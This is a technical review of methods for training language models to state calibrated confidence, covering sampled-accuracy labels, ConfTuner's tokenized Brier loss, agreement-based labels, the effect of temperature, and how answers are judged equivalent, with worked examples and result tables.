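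The training did change the reasoning, although the loss excluded it. GPT-4.1 judged that the fine-tuned Llama checked its own work in 20% of its GSM8K responses, compared with under 1.5% before fine-tuning. Responses grew by 62 tokens on average. They were 49 tokens shorter when the model was trained on random labels instead of real ones, so most of the growth depended on the labels being correct.

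### Labels piled up at 0 and 1

Cacioli's experiment shows that the result of training depends heavily on which sampled accuracies are in the training data. Before training, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, reached 0.805 on the last layer and 0.837 on a middle one, so the activations contained much better information than the stated confidence.

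Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct answers into a percentage. The percentage rose from 5% for none correct, 15% for one and 25% for two to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. Each training example consisted of the question, the model's most common answer and this percentage.

The loss covered the answer as well as the percentage, so a wrong answer in the data would have taught Gemma to repeat it. To prevent this, the preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right. The filter had to keep every question that Gemma got right ten times and drop every question that it got wrong ten times, so its effect follows from the published counts:

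| Correct answers out of ten | Questions sampled | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 | 308 | 144 |
| 0 | 729 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,107 |

Before filtering, 84.6% of the questions were at one extreme or the other. After filtering, no 5% labels were left, and 87% of the remaining labels were 95%. A model can fit such data well by writing 95% for every question, and Gemma learned to do almost exactly that. AUROC fell to 0.509, which met the preregistered condition for stopping the project.

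Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions with the same settings. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, while a copy trained on shuffled labels reached 0.501. This experiment is exploratory because Cacioli designed the change after seeing the failure, and it used only one model and one random seed. The large gap between the two scores makes it unlikely that the new answer format alone caused the improvement.

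The fine-tuned Gemma gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its AUROC of 0.774 is therefore roughly the average of the share of right answers given 95% (about 78%) and the share of wrong answers given 5% (about 77%). In effect, it had learned to sort its answers into probably right and probably wrong. Among questions of medium difficulty, its confidence showed no sign of ranking right answers above wrong ones.

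The stated numbers are much too extreme, since actual accuracy is 22% at "5%" and 77% at "95%". Replacing the two stated numbers with these accuracies is an easy fix that would cut the Brier score from about 0.21 to about 0.17 and leave the AUROC unchanged.

Cacioli compares the stated confidence's AUROC of 0.774 with the 0.999 from counting correct samples, but that count requires the answer key. The linear probe is a fairer benchmark, and the stated confidence came fairly close to the probe's 0.805 to 0.837. The stated confidence also beat the entropy of the first answer token (how spread out the model's probabilities are), which scored 0.701. On MMLU, where the questions were unlike the training data, the stated confidence's AUROC was only 0.616.

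Computing the loss only on the confidence tokens, as Jang and colleagues did, would solve the same problem more simply than the filter, because wrong answers could stay in the data without the model learning to give them. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each part of the scale, as Wang and colleagues did, would also reduce the pile-up.

The severity of the pile-up depends on the model and the sampling. Yang and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Olmo 3 7B, also on TriviaQA, and found that its sampled accuracy was rarely exactly 0 or 1. Some of the difference comes from the number of samples. A question with a 3% chance of a right answer will usually score 0 out of 10. With 100 samples it will usually have at least one right answer, but its sampled accuracy will still be close to 0.

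### How many samples a label needs

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly and the samples are independent, the number of correct answers out of k follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the label is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/k)

For p = 0.5 and k = 10, the standard error is 0.16, so a question that the model gets right half the time could easily get a label of 30% or 70%. The error shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

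| Chance of a right answer | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Yang and colleagues give a rule for choosing k, the number of samples per question. A researcher needs roughly 0.96/ε² samples to be about 95% sure that a label is within ε of the model's true chance of answering correctly, whatever that chance is. A margin of ten percentage points requires 97 samples, and five points requires 385. They used 100 samples per question to test confidence scores.

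The rule relies on a normal approximation that works badly near 0 and 1, where most of Gemma's labels were. For 0 correct answers out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the label were exact. But a question with a 10% chance of a right answer gets no correct answers in ten samples about 35% of the time, and one with a 25% chance still gets none about 6% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that with n samples, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. To measure very rare successes, that project drew at least 16,384 samples per problem.

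Ten samples may still be enough for training, because the sampling errors average to zero over many questions. Li, Shung and Stadie estimated that noise in the ten-sample targets used for testing would give even a perfect predictor a Brier score of 0.003 to 0.008, depending on the dataset. Their trained models scored 0.092 to 0.111, more than 13 times that minimum in each case, so nearly all of the error came from the models' failure to predict their own accuracy.

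That minimum is so low partly because labels near 0 or 1 contain little noise. On the hospital cases, the models were right about 82% of the time on average. If they had had an 82% chance of being right on every case, the minimum would have been 0.015, five times the actual figure. On most cases, the models must therefore have been almost always right or almost always wrong, as in Cacioli's data.

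Ten samples also help when the model states its confidence by greedy decoding. If the model gets a set of similar-looking questions right 90% of the time, their most common ten-sample label is 90%, whereas right-or-wrong labels and groups of three would both lead the model to write 100%. This only helps if similar-looking questions have similar chances of being answered correctly. Gemma's similar-looking questions were apparently a mixture of ones it always got right and ones it always got wrong, so no number of samples would have made 50% a common label.

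For a fixed budget of answers, sampling more questions is therefore usually better than sampling each question more often. The main exception is testing, where noise in the target makes a good confidence score look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting s(1 − s)/(k − 1) from each question's squared error, where s is the question's sampled accuracy and k is the number of answers sampled for it.

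### The effect of temperature

Sampled accuracy also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. At temperature T, a token with probability q gets a new probability proportional to q^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the most likely token. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

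For the question about Australia's capital, a single token might decide between Sydney at 0.6, Canberra at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.1. The chance of the correct answer would then be 0.30 at temperature 1, 0.26 at 0.7, 0.20 at 0.5 and 0 with greedy decoding. If the correct answer were the most probable one, lowering the temperature would raise its chance towards 1. Low temperatures therefore push labels towards 0 or 1. Cacioli sampled at 0.7, which probably added to the pile-up, while Kadavath and colleagues sampled at 1.

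A model's average accuracy may not show these shifts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four recent models on 1,094 questions. The share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model at ten temperatures. Its accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, while its answers to individual questions became much more varied, with the average share of the most common answer falling from 66% to 30%. Gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. A stable average therefore doesn't prove that labels collected at one temperature are right for another.

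Some models lose accuracy overall at higher temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Labels collected from one of the first six at a high temperature would be far too low for normal use.

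The samples should be drawn at the temperature people will use. Cacioli sampled at 0.7 but tested greedy answers, and sampled and greedy accuracy differ most on questions in the middle of the scale. If six of ten sampled answers are right and agree with one another, the greedy answer is very likely to be right too, so a label of 60% is too low for it.

Accuracy on a question also depends on the prompt. Jang and colleagues had their fine-tuned Llama state its confidence before answering, and it gave 10% on 143 test questions. When they asked it to try a different approach to those questions, accuracy rose by 55 percentage points. Asking for confidence first had lowered accuracy in other tests, so part of the rise may only have offset that loss. Still, a stated confidence of 10% clearly did not mean that the model was unable to solve the question.

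### The objection that sampled accuracy hides the model's beliefs

Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Sampling to Cognition* that sampled accuracy is a poor guide to a model's internal confidence. Suppose a model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten. It may have given the same wrong answer every time, which suggests a firm false belief, or ten different answers, which suggests it is guessing. Sampled accuracy is 0 in both cases. They make a similar argument about questions the model sometimes gets right. Three correct answers out of ten mean something different if the other seven are all the same than if they vary.

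They support this with ten answers per TriviaQA question from Llama 3 8B. Among questions with the same sampled accuracy, the spread of the wrong answers varied widely. Their alternative label takes the spread into account. Let s be the sampled accuracy and H the entropy of the wrong answers, scaled so that it is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if all ten samples are wrong in different ways:

- If no sample is right, the label is 0.25 × (1 − share of "I don't know" answers) × (1 − H).
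- If at least one sample is right, the label is s + 0.25 × (1 − s) × H, with "I don't know" counted as one more kind of wrong answer.

With six Sydneys, three Canberras and one Melbourne, the label is 33% instead of 30%. If the seven wrong answers were seven different cities, the label would be 45%. The higher label makes sense for greedy decoding, because Canberra would be the most common answer in that case and the greedy answer would probably be right.

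The formula for questions with no correct samples is harder to defend. A model that says "Sydney" ten times gets a label of 25%, although its sampled accuracy is 0. If it says "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, the label drops to 10%, even though its accuracy has risen. The higher label is reasonable if stated confidence is meant to report how firmly the model holds a belief. But someone deciding whether to trust the answer wants to know the chance that it is right, and the label overstates that chance when the model has a firm misconception.

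The new label predicted whether the model's final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.881 for Llama, compared with 0.850 for sampled accuracy. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.856 and 0.839. Both measures use the answer key, so they could serve as training labels but not as confidence scores when the answer is unknown.

Li, He and colleagues also trained both models on each kind of label using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. On the two datasets used for training, the new label gave an average ECE of 7.5% for Llama and 7.8% for Mistral, compared with 10.2% and 14.8% for sampled accuracy. On four other datasets, it gave a lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons, though the difference was 0.3 points or less in three of those. The largest gains were on sports questions.

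The paper's final test compared questions that the model always got right with questions that it always got wrong, with answers that varied between samples. The model trained on the new label gave an average confidence of 9.14 out of 10 on the first group and 5.44 on the second. The model trained on sampled accuracy gave 8.11 and 6.94, a much smaller gap. The two labels are almost identical for these questions, although the paper credits the new label with providing a clearer signal. Sampled accuracy is exactly 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, while the new label is 1 and less than 0.05.

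The advantage must therefore come from other training questions, perhaps those to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The model may have trouble telling these from questions it gets right, so labeling them 0 could interfere with what it learns about both. This would fit Yax and colleagues' finding that models trained on exact accuracies partly learn to predict how concentrated their answers are. Even with the new label, the model's stated confidence averaged more than 50% on questions it had never answered correctly.

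## Right-or-wrong labels with a scoring-rule loss

Group accuracy and sampled accuracy both average many outcomes into one number before training. *ConfTuner* instead trains on a single right-or-wrong label for each question. Training on such labels with cross-entropy pushes greedily decoded confidence to 0% or 100%, and Wang and colleagues got their worst Brier scores from that combination. *ConfTuner* replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is lowest when the model writes its actual chance of being right.

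The paper objects that repeated sampling adds random noise as well as cost, but a single outcome is noisier than the average of ten.

### The tokenized Brier score

Training has two steps for each example. The model writes its answer and reaches the position where the confidence number comes next. There it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. ConfTuner keeps only the scores of the allowed confidence values, such as 0 to 100, and rescales them into probabilities that sum to 1. It then computes the tokenized Brier score, where qᵢ is the probability of confidence value i, N is the highest value, and y is the outcome (1 or 0):

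tokenized Brier score = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

The loss sums the squared difference between each possible confidence value and the outcome, weighted by the probability that the model would write that value. This sum is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities.

Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of being right on some kind of question. The expected loss for each confidence value is then:

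| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

When answers are right 70% of the time, the expected loss at confidence p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Cross-entropy would instead train the model to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. The expected loss would then be 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42, twice as high as for writing "70%" every time.

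The expected score is an average of the losses in the last column, weighted by the model's probabilities. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest item, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the value nearest the true chance. This is the paper's main theorem, and it means that greedy decoding, which picks the most likely value, returns that nearest value if the model has learned the best distribution.

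The result depends on squaring before averaging. A loss that first averaged the possible confidence values, then squared the gap between that average and the outcome, would also be lowest at an average of 0.7. But the split between "100%" and "0%" already has that average, so training could leave the model with that split, and greedy decoding would still return "100%".

The theorem assumes a fixed set of confidence values, each a single token. *ConfTuner* used 0 to 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0 to 9 for Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, probably because Qwen and Ministral split longer numbers into separate digits. The 0-to-9 scale should lose little precision, since no probability is more than 0.056 from one of its ten values. On Llama, ECE was 0.061 with the 0-to-9 scale and 0.041 with the 0-to-100 scale.

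### Models that start out overconfident

This loss can be slow to correct a model that nearly always writes the same confidence, because the gradient for each confidence value is its current probability times the difference between its loss and the average loss. Wang and colleagues proved that correction can be slow in reinforcement learning with a Brier-score reward, whose expected value is this loss with the sign reversed.

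Suppose a model gives "100%" a probability of 0.99 and "70%" a probability of 0.01, and its true chance of being right is 0.7. The push towards "70%" is 0.01 × (0.299 − 0.21), or about 0.0009. Cross-entropy with a constructed label of 70% would give a push of 0.99, about a thousand times larger. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, which reduces this difference but may not remove it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier term to the reward for a right answer, and *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic scoring rule. Both use reinforcement learning, which has the further disadvantage of giving feedback only on the confidence values the model happens to write, while ConfTuner computes the loss over all the values at once.

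In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B using reinforcement learning with a Brier term. Average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They did little tuning, so better settings might have worked. ConfTuner, by contrast, improved the same model's calibration.

### Where the averaging happens

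The theorem applies to a question that the model has some fixed chance of getting right. But the model states its confidence after answering, so for each exact input the chance is 0 or 1, and a model that memorised its training data would do best by always writing "0%" or "100%". The model learns to write "70%" only because it can't distinguish some right answers from some wrong ones. ConfTuner therefore still averages over groups of similar questions, but it does so through training, and the groups consist of questions the model treats alike.

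This method works only if training stops before the model memorises individual outcomes. *ConfTuner* trained for two or three passes over the data and adjusted only small matrices added to the model, which probably helped prevent memorisation.

The gradient of the tokenized Brier score is linear in the outcome y, so ten right-or-wrong labels for the same input have the same average gradient as a single label equal to their mean. If the labels all refer to the same answer, using ten outcomes instead of one therefore changes only the noise in the gradient and the resources needed.

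The more kinds of question the model distinguishes, the less a small training set can average out the noise in the labels. With 2,000 outcomes and ten equally common kinds, each kind has 200 outcomes. If the model is right 70% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy for each kind is about three percentage points. With a hundred kinds, it is about ten points.

Sampling each question more often may not help much. Among questions that the model treats alike, let m be the average chance of a right answer and σ² the variance of the chances. A label made from k samples then has a variance of:

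label variance = σ² + (m(1 − m) − σ²)/k

If the model has a 0.7 chance of answering each question correctly, averaging ten sampled answers per question instead of using one cuts the variance of the labels from 0.21 to 0.021. If it always gets 70% of the questions right and always gets the other 30% wrong, the variance is 0.21 with one sample or ten, so the nine extra answers add no information. Gemma was close to this second case in Cacioli's experiment, so right-or-wrong labels would have lost little there.

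### Results on three models

*ConfTuner* trained each of its three models on one response to each of 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o marked the HotpotQA answers right or wrong. The paper tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four datasets not used in training: grade-school mathematics, trivia, questions with implicit reasoning steps, and questions that often mislead people.

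The comparison included three other methods:

- Ensemble asks the untrained model for answers and confidence three times and averages the stated numbers.
- LACIE trains the model to prefer confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones, using another model's judgment of how confident each response sounds.
- SaySelf, Xu and colleagues' method, uses labels based on how consistent the sampled responses are.

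Each cell gives average ECE, then average AUROC, over the five datasets.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.277 / 0.592 | 0.378 / 0.616 | 0.439 / 0.522 |
| Ensemble | 0.276 / 0.593 | 0.360 / 0.613 | 0.417 / 0.595 |
| LACIE | 0.239 / 0.623 | 0.340 / 0.646 | 0.368 / 0.580 |
| SaySelf | 0.249 / 0.592 | 0.341 / 0.619 | 0.406 / 0.574 |
| ConfTuner | 0.108 / 0.674 | 0.287 / 0.686 | 0.188 / 0.681 |

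ConfTuner had the best averages for every model. Training took about four minutes on four GPUs, and larger training sets of up to 10,000 examples brought little gain.

Qwen improved much less than the other models on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training. ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen. Qwen answered 29% of these questions correctly, so its average stated confidence was probably still around 70%. One possible cause is that Qwen started out overconfident and learned slowly.

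For Llama, ConfTuner mainly improved calibration. The probability that untrained Llama assigns to its own answer being true had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, but its ECE was worse, at 0.343. Untrained Llama could therefore already rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct about as well as ConfTuner, and training taught it to state confidence on a more accurate scale.

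That scale depends on the training questions. Training Llama on mathematics instead of HotpotQA lowered its ECE on mathematics from 0.128 to 0.075 but raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231. One would expect this if the model averages outcomes over the kinds of question it has seen.

The experiments don't show that constructed labels are unnecessary, because LACIE and SaySelf differ from ConfTuner in training data and loss as well as labels, and none of the competing methods uses sampled accuracy. A direct test would train the same model with the same loss, once on each kind of label.

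### Comparisons from 2026

Xi and colleagues came closer to such a test. They trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and compared it with models fine-tuned on other labels. For one set of labels, they trained a linear probe on right-or-wrong outcomes and averaged its scores over 20 responses to each question. The last three columns of the table are averages over three unfamiliar sets of factual questions.

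| Method or label | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC | Other Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe score | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

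ConfTuner beat sampled accuracy on every measure, although it trains on single outcomes. On the training questions, one outcome estimated a question's accuracy with a typical error of 0.239, compared with 0.077 for the average of ten. The probe scores were also less accurate than the ten-sample average, but training on them still produced a better model than training on sampled accuracy. ConfTuner and the probe both learn from right-or-wrong outcomes across many questions. ConfTuner does so through its loss, while the probe is trained first and its scores then serve as constructed labels.

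The comparison has several confounds. Xi and colleagues ran ConfTuner only once, and they started it from the finished Qwen model, while the other methods started from an earlier checkpoint. The later start probably didn't help ConfTuner, because a similar probe method had a slightly higher ECE on the unfamiliar questions when it started from the finished model (0.135 versus 0.113). More seriously, the sampled accuracies came from answers at a temperature of 1.5, while testing used 0.6.

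Cross-entropy probably explains some of the poor result for sampled accuracy. In a separate experiment on MMLU, models answered the same prompt repeatedly, and the standard deviation of the stated confidence was 0.198 for the model trained on sampled accuracy and 0.088 for the model trained on probe scores. The variances differ by 0.031 and the two Brier scores by 0.035, so random variation in the stated confidence could account for most of the Brier score gap. ConfTuner's loss penalises this variation directly, but the experiment did not include ConfTuner.

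In Xi and colleagues' tests, a clear drawback of ConfTuner was that the final confidence sometimes disagreed with a value the model had given while reasoning. About 22% of responses included such a value, which the loss did not cover. In 28% of those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% before training. In one typical case, the reasoning ended at around 60% and the final confidence was 20%.

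Results on medical images were less favourable. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) adapted ConfTuner to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. Training on 4,000 questions from one dataset reduced ECE on that dataset from 0.146 to 0.074 for MedGemma 4B and from 0.381 to 0.068 for Qwen2-VL 7B. ECE also fell on two datasets not used in training, but remained between 0.229 and 0.561. When they trained MedGemma on a different dataset, its average ECE across all three rose slightly, from 0.416 to 0.437.

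Senoglu and colleagues' method keeps the tokenized Brier score but replaces each right-or-wrong label with accuracy over ten samples. With MedGemma, its average ECE was 0.155, versus 0.311 for ConfTuner, and its average AUROC was 0.693, versus 0.599. The method also trains on altered versions of each question and adds other terms to the loss, so these gains may not come from the graded labels alone.

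One of those terms pulls confidence towards 50%, because the team found that training otherwise pushed it to the extremes. The Brier term has weight λ and this term has weight 1 − λ, so their sum is lowest at a confidence of λp + (1 − λ)/2, where p is the true chance of a right answer. For MedGemma, λ was 0.2, so these two terms alone would keep confidence between 40% and 60% for any value of p. A further term rewards differences in confidence between versions of a question, so the actual range can be wider. The pull towards 50% still probably explains how the method's ECE compared with ConfTuner's. It was worse (0.184 versus 0.074) on the training dataset, where the method's accuracy was 80.5%, and much better (0.097 versus 0.299) on a dataset where its accuracy was 46.3%.

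## Agreement among sampled answers, with no answer key

Unlike the labels described so far, agreement needs no answer key, so researchers can use any questions, including ones that nobody has answered. The method assumes that a model repeats right answers more than wrong ones, which is often true but fails badly on some questions.

### What a model learns from agreement

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on labels derived from agreement among sampled answers. (They later retitled the paper *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*.) They used 2,000 training questions from MMLU-Pro, 2,000 from GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA, and sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They matched multiple-choice letters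 and numbers directly and had GPT-4.1 group the free-form trivia answers by meaning. The training example used the answer from the largest group, and that group's share of the ten samples was the agreement score.

Questions with ten identical answers were especially common, so the team removed many of them to stop them dominating the data. Unlike Cacioli's filter, this step doesn't need an answer key, but it leaves a harder set of questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 84% of the original trivia questions but only 56% of those in the test set.

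The team trained the study's main models on agreement scores first corrected with an answer key, which brought their ECE down to between 0.04 and 0.08. As a control, the team trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw scores. The table compares this model's stated confidence with the ten-sample agreement scores on the test questions.

| Test questions | ECE, before → after | ECE of agreement itself | AUROC, before → after | AUROC of agreement itself |
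|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.79 |

Training roughly halved the calibration error, but the model was still far too confident because its training labels were far too high. Training also improved discrimination on all three sets. Correcting the labels with the answer key helped this model's calibration but did not improve its discrimination further.

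On TriviaQA, the trained model's confidence even ranked answers better than the agreement scores did. Training may have averaged out some of the noise in ten-sample counts. The two scores also apply to slightly different answers, since the model's confidence is for a single answer and the agreement score is for the most common of ten.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on a task without numeric confidence, in which it saw two questions and chose the one with the higher agreement score. On new MMLU-Pro pairs, it chose the higher-scoring question 72% of the time, up from 57% before training. Among pairs where it answered exactly one question correctly, it chose that question 64% of the time, up from 55%. On GSM8K, it got better at choosing the higher-scoring question (from 61% to 75%) but not at choosing the one it answered correctly (from 75% to 74%). The training did not improve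 the confidence numbers it gave for single questions.

### Which answer the samples are compared with

Choosing the most common answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did, biases the label upwards. Suppose a model picks among ten answers with equal probability. Each answer has a 10% chance, but the largest group in ten samples will contain about 27% of them on average, because some answers will appear more often than others by chance. The bias shrinks with more samples and is small when one answer clearly dominates.

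A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the answer first and then comparing it with fresh samples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses this approach and leaves the chosen answer out of the count, since it would always agree with itself. If the chosen answer is Sydney, the expected label equals the model's chance of saying Sydney again.

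SaySelf, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead measures the size of a group that contains a correct answer:

1. Sample 100 responses to a question from HotpotQA at temperature 1.2, each with its reasoning.
2. Turn each response into a vector with Instructor, an embedding model, and group responses whose similarity reaches 0.9.
3. Pick one response at random from each group and check whether it contains the reference answer.
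4. Drop the question if none of the picked responses is correct. Otherwise keep a correct one as the training answer.
5. Divide the size of its group by 100, multiply by 10 and round. A group of 80 gives a label of 8 out of 10.

SaySelf therefore needs an answer key, even though its label is a group size. If 30 of the 100 responses said Canberra and the grouping were perfect, the label would be 3, the same as sampled accuracy. In practice it could be lower, because the vectors also represent the reasoning, and two responses that reach Canberra by different reasoning may fall into different groups. It could also be higher if wrong responses ended up in the Canberra group, since the method checks only one response from each group.

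Dropping questions without a correct response also removes many of the cases where the model should express low confidence. The filter is milder than Cacioli's because it keeps questions the model usually gets wrong, as long as one group yields a correct response. After fine-tuning alone, the model tended to give similar confidence to right and wrong responses. Xu and colleagues therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong outcomes, so SaySelf's final performance is only partly due to its labels.

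*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) asks the model for its confidence in each response and weights the response by that confidence when computing each answer's share. If the model gave the six Sydney responses a confidence of 0.5 each, the three Canberra responses 0.9 each and the one Melbourne response 0.3, Sydney's share would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and Canberra's would rise from 0.3 to 0.45. The weighting only helps if the model is already less confident in its wrong answers, which is what the training is supposed to teach it.

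### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Suppose the six Sydney replies consist of four that say "Sydney" and two that say "The capital city of Australia is Sydney". The label then depends on how the researcher groups them:

| Grouping | Largest group | Label |
|---|---|---|
| By meaning | Sydney, 6 samples | 0.6 |
| By exact wording | "Sydney", 4 samples | 0.4 |
| By topic only | All 10 samples | 1.0 |

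If the six Sydney replies had used three wordings twice each, grouping by exact wording would have made Canberra the largest group, with a label of 0.3, so the answer in the training example would have changed too. Splitting Sydney brings the label closer to the truth only because Sydney is wrong. The same split would turn a correct label of 1.0 for "Paris" into 0.6 or less. These errors don't average out, because questions with long or varied answers will consistently get lower labels than questions with one-word answers.

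*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) shows that the standard automatic methods make both kinds of error on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. A general-purpose embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of a correct answer and the same answer with its key fact changed. That is above SaySelf's threshold of 0.9, although SaySelf's embedding model and longer responses might produce different scores.

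Entailment models tend to make the opposite error, missing that two answers are equivalent. These models predict whether one sentence logically follows from another, and researchers usually treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other. For pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence with the same meaning, the average score was only 0.29.

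Hoche and colleagues trained a small model to compare answers. They sampled answers to the same question from Llama 3.1 8B and used a judge model to mark them against an answer key. They then trained the comparison model to place right answers close together and far from wrong ones. The model's input includes the question as well as the answer, so it can learn which part of a sentence matters. It also groups identical wrong answers together, as a measure of agreement should.

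Putting the new comparison into seven existing measures of disagreement among 20 samples improved AUROC in 120 of 126 tests. The best average rose from 0.68 to 0.76. On TriviaQA, one measure based on groups of answers rose from 0.577, little better than guessing, to 0.840. The share of answers in the largest group is not one of the seven measures, but it depends on the same judgments about which answers match. The comparison model needs an answer key for its training, but not for the questions whose answers it later compares.

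Entailment models are also slower, because they have to compare every pair of answers. With 20 samples per question, this took more than a second, while the trained model, which reads each answer once, took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. The difference would be much larger with SaySelf's 100 samples, which would make 4,950 pairs per question.

A large language model such as GPT-4.1 can also do the grouping. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier evidence that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 87% of entailment judgments, just as often as the raters agreed with each other. The raters therefore disagreed with each other on about one pair in eight.

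The method of comparing answers may matter less when the answers are very short. Zollo and colleagues replaced entailment with exact string matching on three sets of factual questions and found no significant difference. Their models put a brief final answer in a marked box, which left little room for different wordings, whereas Hoche and colleagues compared answers that were often whole sentences.

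### Temperature

Lower temperatures raise agreement with the most common answer, whether or not it is right. In the Australian example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of Sydney from 0.60 to 0.78 and makes Canberra, the correct answer, less likely. The gap between agreement and accuracy grows from 0.30 to 0.59, and it reaches 1 at temperature 0.

Unlike sampled accuracy, agreement has no natural temperature, because the chance of repeating an answer is only a proxy for the chance that the answer is right. A researcher could raise the temperature until average agreement equals average accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires an answer key. For the forecasting model described earlier, agreement labels could have been anywhere from far too high to somewhat too low, depending on the temperature.

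Moderate changes in sampling temperature may do little harm. Zollo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the comparison samples and found no significant effect on their results, although 0.9 seemed slightly better.

### Mistakes that the model repeats

A model can repeat a misconception as consistently as a fact, and a label based on agreement will then be high even though the answer is wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, looked for such cases among 100 TriviaQA questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer to each question and then sampled three more. They checked every apparent error by hand, reclassified as correct seven answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and excluded one disputed question about the origin of French fries.

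DeepSeek Flash made nine errors on the remaining 99 questions, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors, and in two of them the extra answers all repeated the error. The repeated errors included one about a boxer and one about where ambulances originated. Agreement labels would have taught the models to be fully confident in these wrong answers.

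The numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 14% to 79% for DeepSeek's four in nine and from 3% to 65% for Sonnet's two in eight. Three samples are also a weak test of unanimity, since an answer with a 75% chance of being repeated will appear in all three 42% of the time. Ten samples would probably have given some of these errors a label below 100%. But the study shows that capable recent models still make mistakes that resampling doesn't expose.

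Agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. The confidence that the models stated without special training did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937. The comparison puts agreement at a disadvantage, because with three samples it can take only four values, and there were only 17 errors to judge by. Still, if a model's stated confidence is already this good, training the model to state agreement instead could make its stated confidence worse.

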